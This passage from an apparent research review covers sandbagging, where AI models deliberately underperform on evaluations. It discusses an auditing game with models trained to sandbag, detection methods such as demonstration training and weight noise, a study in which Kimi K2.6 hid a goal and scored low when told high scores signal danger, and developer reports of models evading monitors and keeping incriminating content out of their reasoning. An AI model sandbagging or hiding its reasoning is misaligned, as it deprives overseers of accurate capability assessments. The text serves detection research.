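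A single demonstration fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. But it also added 10 points to Baobab's score on the science questions and to the trusted Llama model's score on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

The size of the gain from training is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's score on the hacking exercise rose by only 13 points with its trigger, so well over half of the 35-point gain from training was ordinary improvement. The blue team also kept the highest-scoring checkpoint from training, which makes every gain look somewhat larger.

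Training on a different task was less informative. Training on a science transcript raised Cedar's scores by 17 points on the hacking exercise and 41 points in tic-tac-toe. But Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercise, and training on other tasks didn't restore its score there. The trusted Llama model also gained 10 points on some reasoning puzzles after training on a programming example, so improvement across tasks isn't a reliable sign of sandbagging either.

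Adding random noise to a model's weights gave another weak signal. Noise usually harms performance, but it can disrupt whatever is holding a model back. After the game, the researchers divided each model's best score under noise by its normal score. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. Taking the best of several noisy runs will push the ratio above 1 by chance, which may partly explain the 1.04. In earlier tests on models that were only told to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. A method that works on models told to sandbag may therefore work much less well on models trained to do so.

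The game shows that a determined developer could defeat current detection methods. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may not represent sandbagging that arises on its own. Their models had learned directly when to fail, while another model might have to reason about it first and leave signs in its written reasoning. Such a model might also resist training better than Cedar and Oak did. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on correct examples before an evaluation even without proof of sandbagging, because this also removes unintentional underperformance.

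### Does performance change with the consequences?

A more direct test changes only what the model is told a good score means. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (October 2026) did this in *Propensities Please* with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They gave the model a goal in its system prompt and told it to conceal that goal. They then asked it ordinary data-analysis questions, with or without a note that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous ability.

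The model never sandbagged on the plain questions, but it sandbagged on 43% of them when the note was added. In its written reasoning, it doubted the note in about half the attempts and then nearly always answered honestly, which helps explain why the figure wasn't higher. When it believed the note, it sandbagged in about 95% of attempts.

Haroen and colleagues then trained the model on invented documents that treated the note as true. Sandbagging rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it. Missing skill can't explain the difference, because the questions were the same in both conditions. Nor can an ordinary habit of sticking to its answers, because nobody challenged them.

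However, the experimenters had supplied the hidden goal in the prompt. They had first looked for models that would hide a goal without such a prompt, and none of 13 open-weight models reliably did so. Those earlier tests gave models a chance to misbehave under threat rather than to underperform, so they are only indirect evidence about sandbagging.

The same comparison could be adapted for a model that rejects valid corrections by giving it the same questions and corrections with and without a note about the consequences of a high score. An obstinate model should repair about as many errors either way, while a sandbagging model should repair fewer with the note and probably make more initial errors. A neutral note of the same length would show how much of the change comes from the extra text. Even then, the model might have read the note about consequences as a request to score low.

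### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' reports contain findings on whether a model can sandbag when testers push it and, separately, on whether it sandbags unasked. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, when pushed to evade its monitors, could sandbag in evaluations without being caught. It also reports that the model had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. These results concern only what the model can do when pushed.

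In a report that covers its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its monitoring found no instances of unprompted sandbagging. The same report describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts to assert things it knew to be false. Here too, a model that misleads when instructed may not do so unprompted.

Bloom and Taylor's *White Box Control at UK AISI*, an earlier report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes no overt signs of sandbagging in the institute's then-recent tests of leading models. Bloom and Taylor had also found that even Llama 3.1 8B could underperform in surprisingly subtle ways when instructed to, so a lack of overt signs is limited reassurance.

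The strength of these negative findings depends on how the developers searched. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, according to *Sandbagging*, a set of notes on the subject. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals or deliberate inaccuracy. The 597 biology transcripts came from a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which removes one cause of low test scores other than deliberate underperformance.

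Even if a grader never missed a case and found no cases in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The larger uncertainty is how many cases the grader would miss. In the auditing game, people and models read Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious.

Anthropic used a similar check on 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi summarises the company's reasoning as a bet that a model is unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. thezvi doubts this will stay true as models become more capable. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning partly support that doubt.
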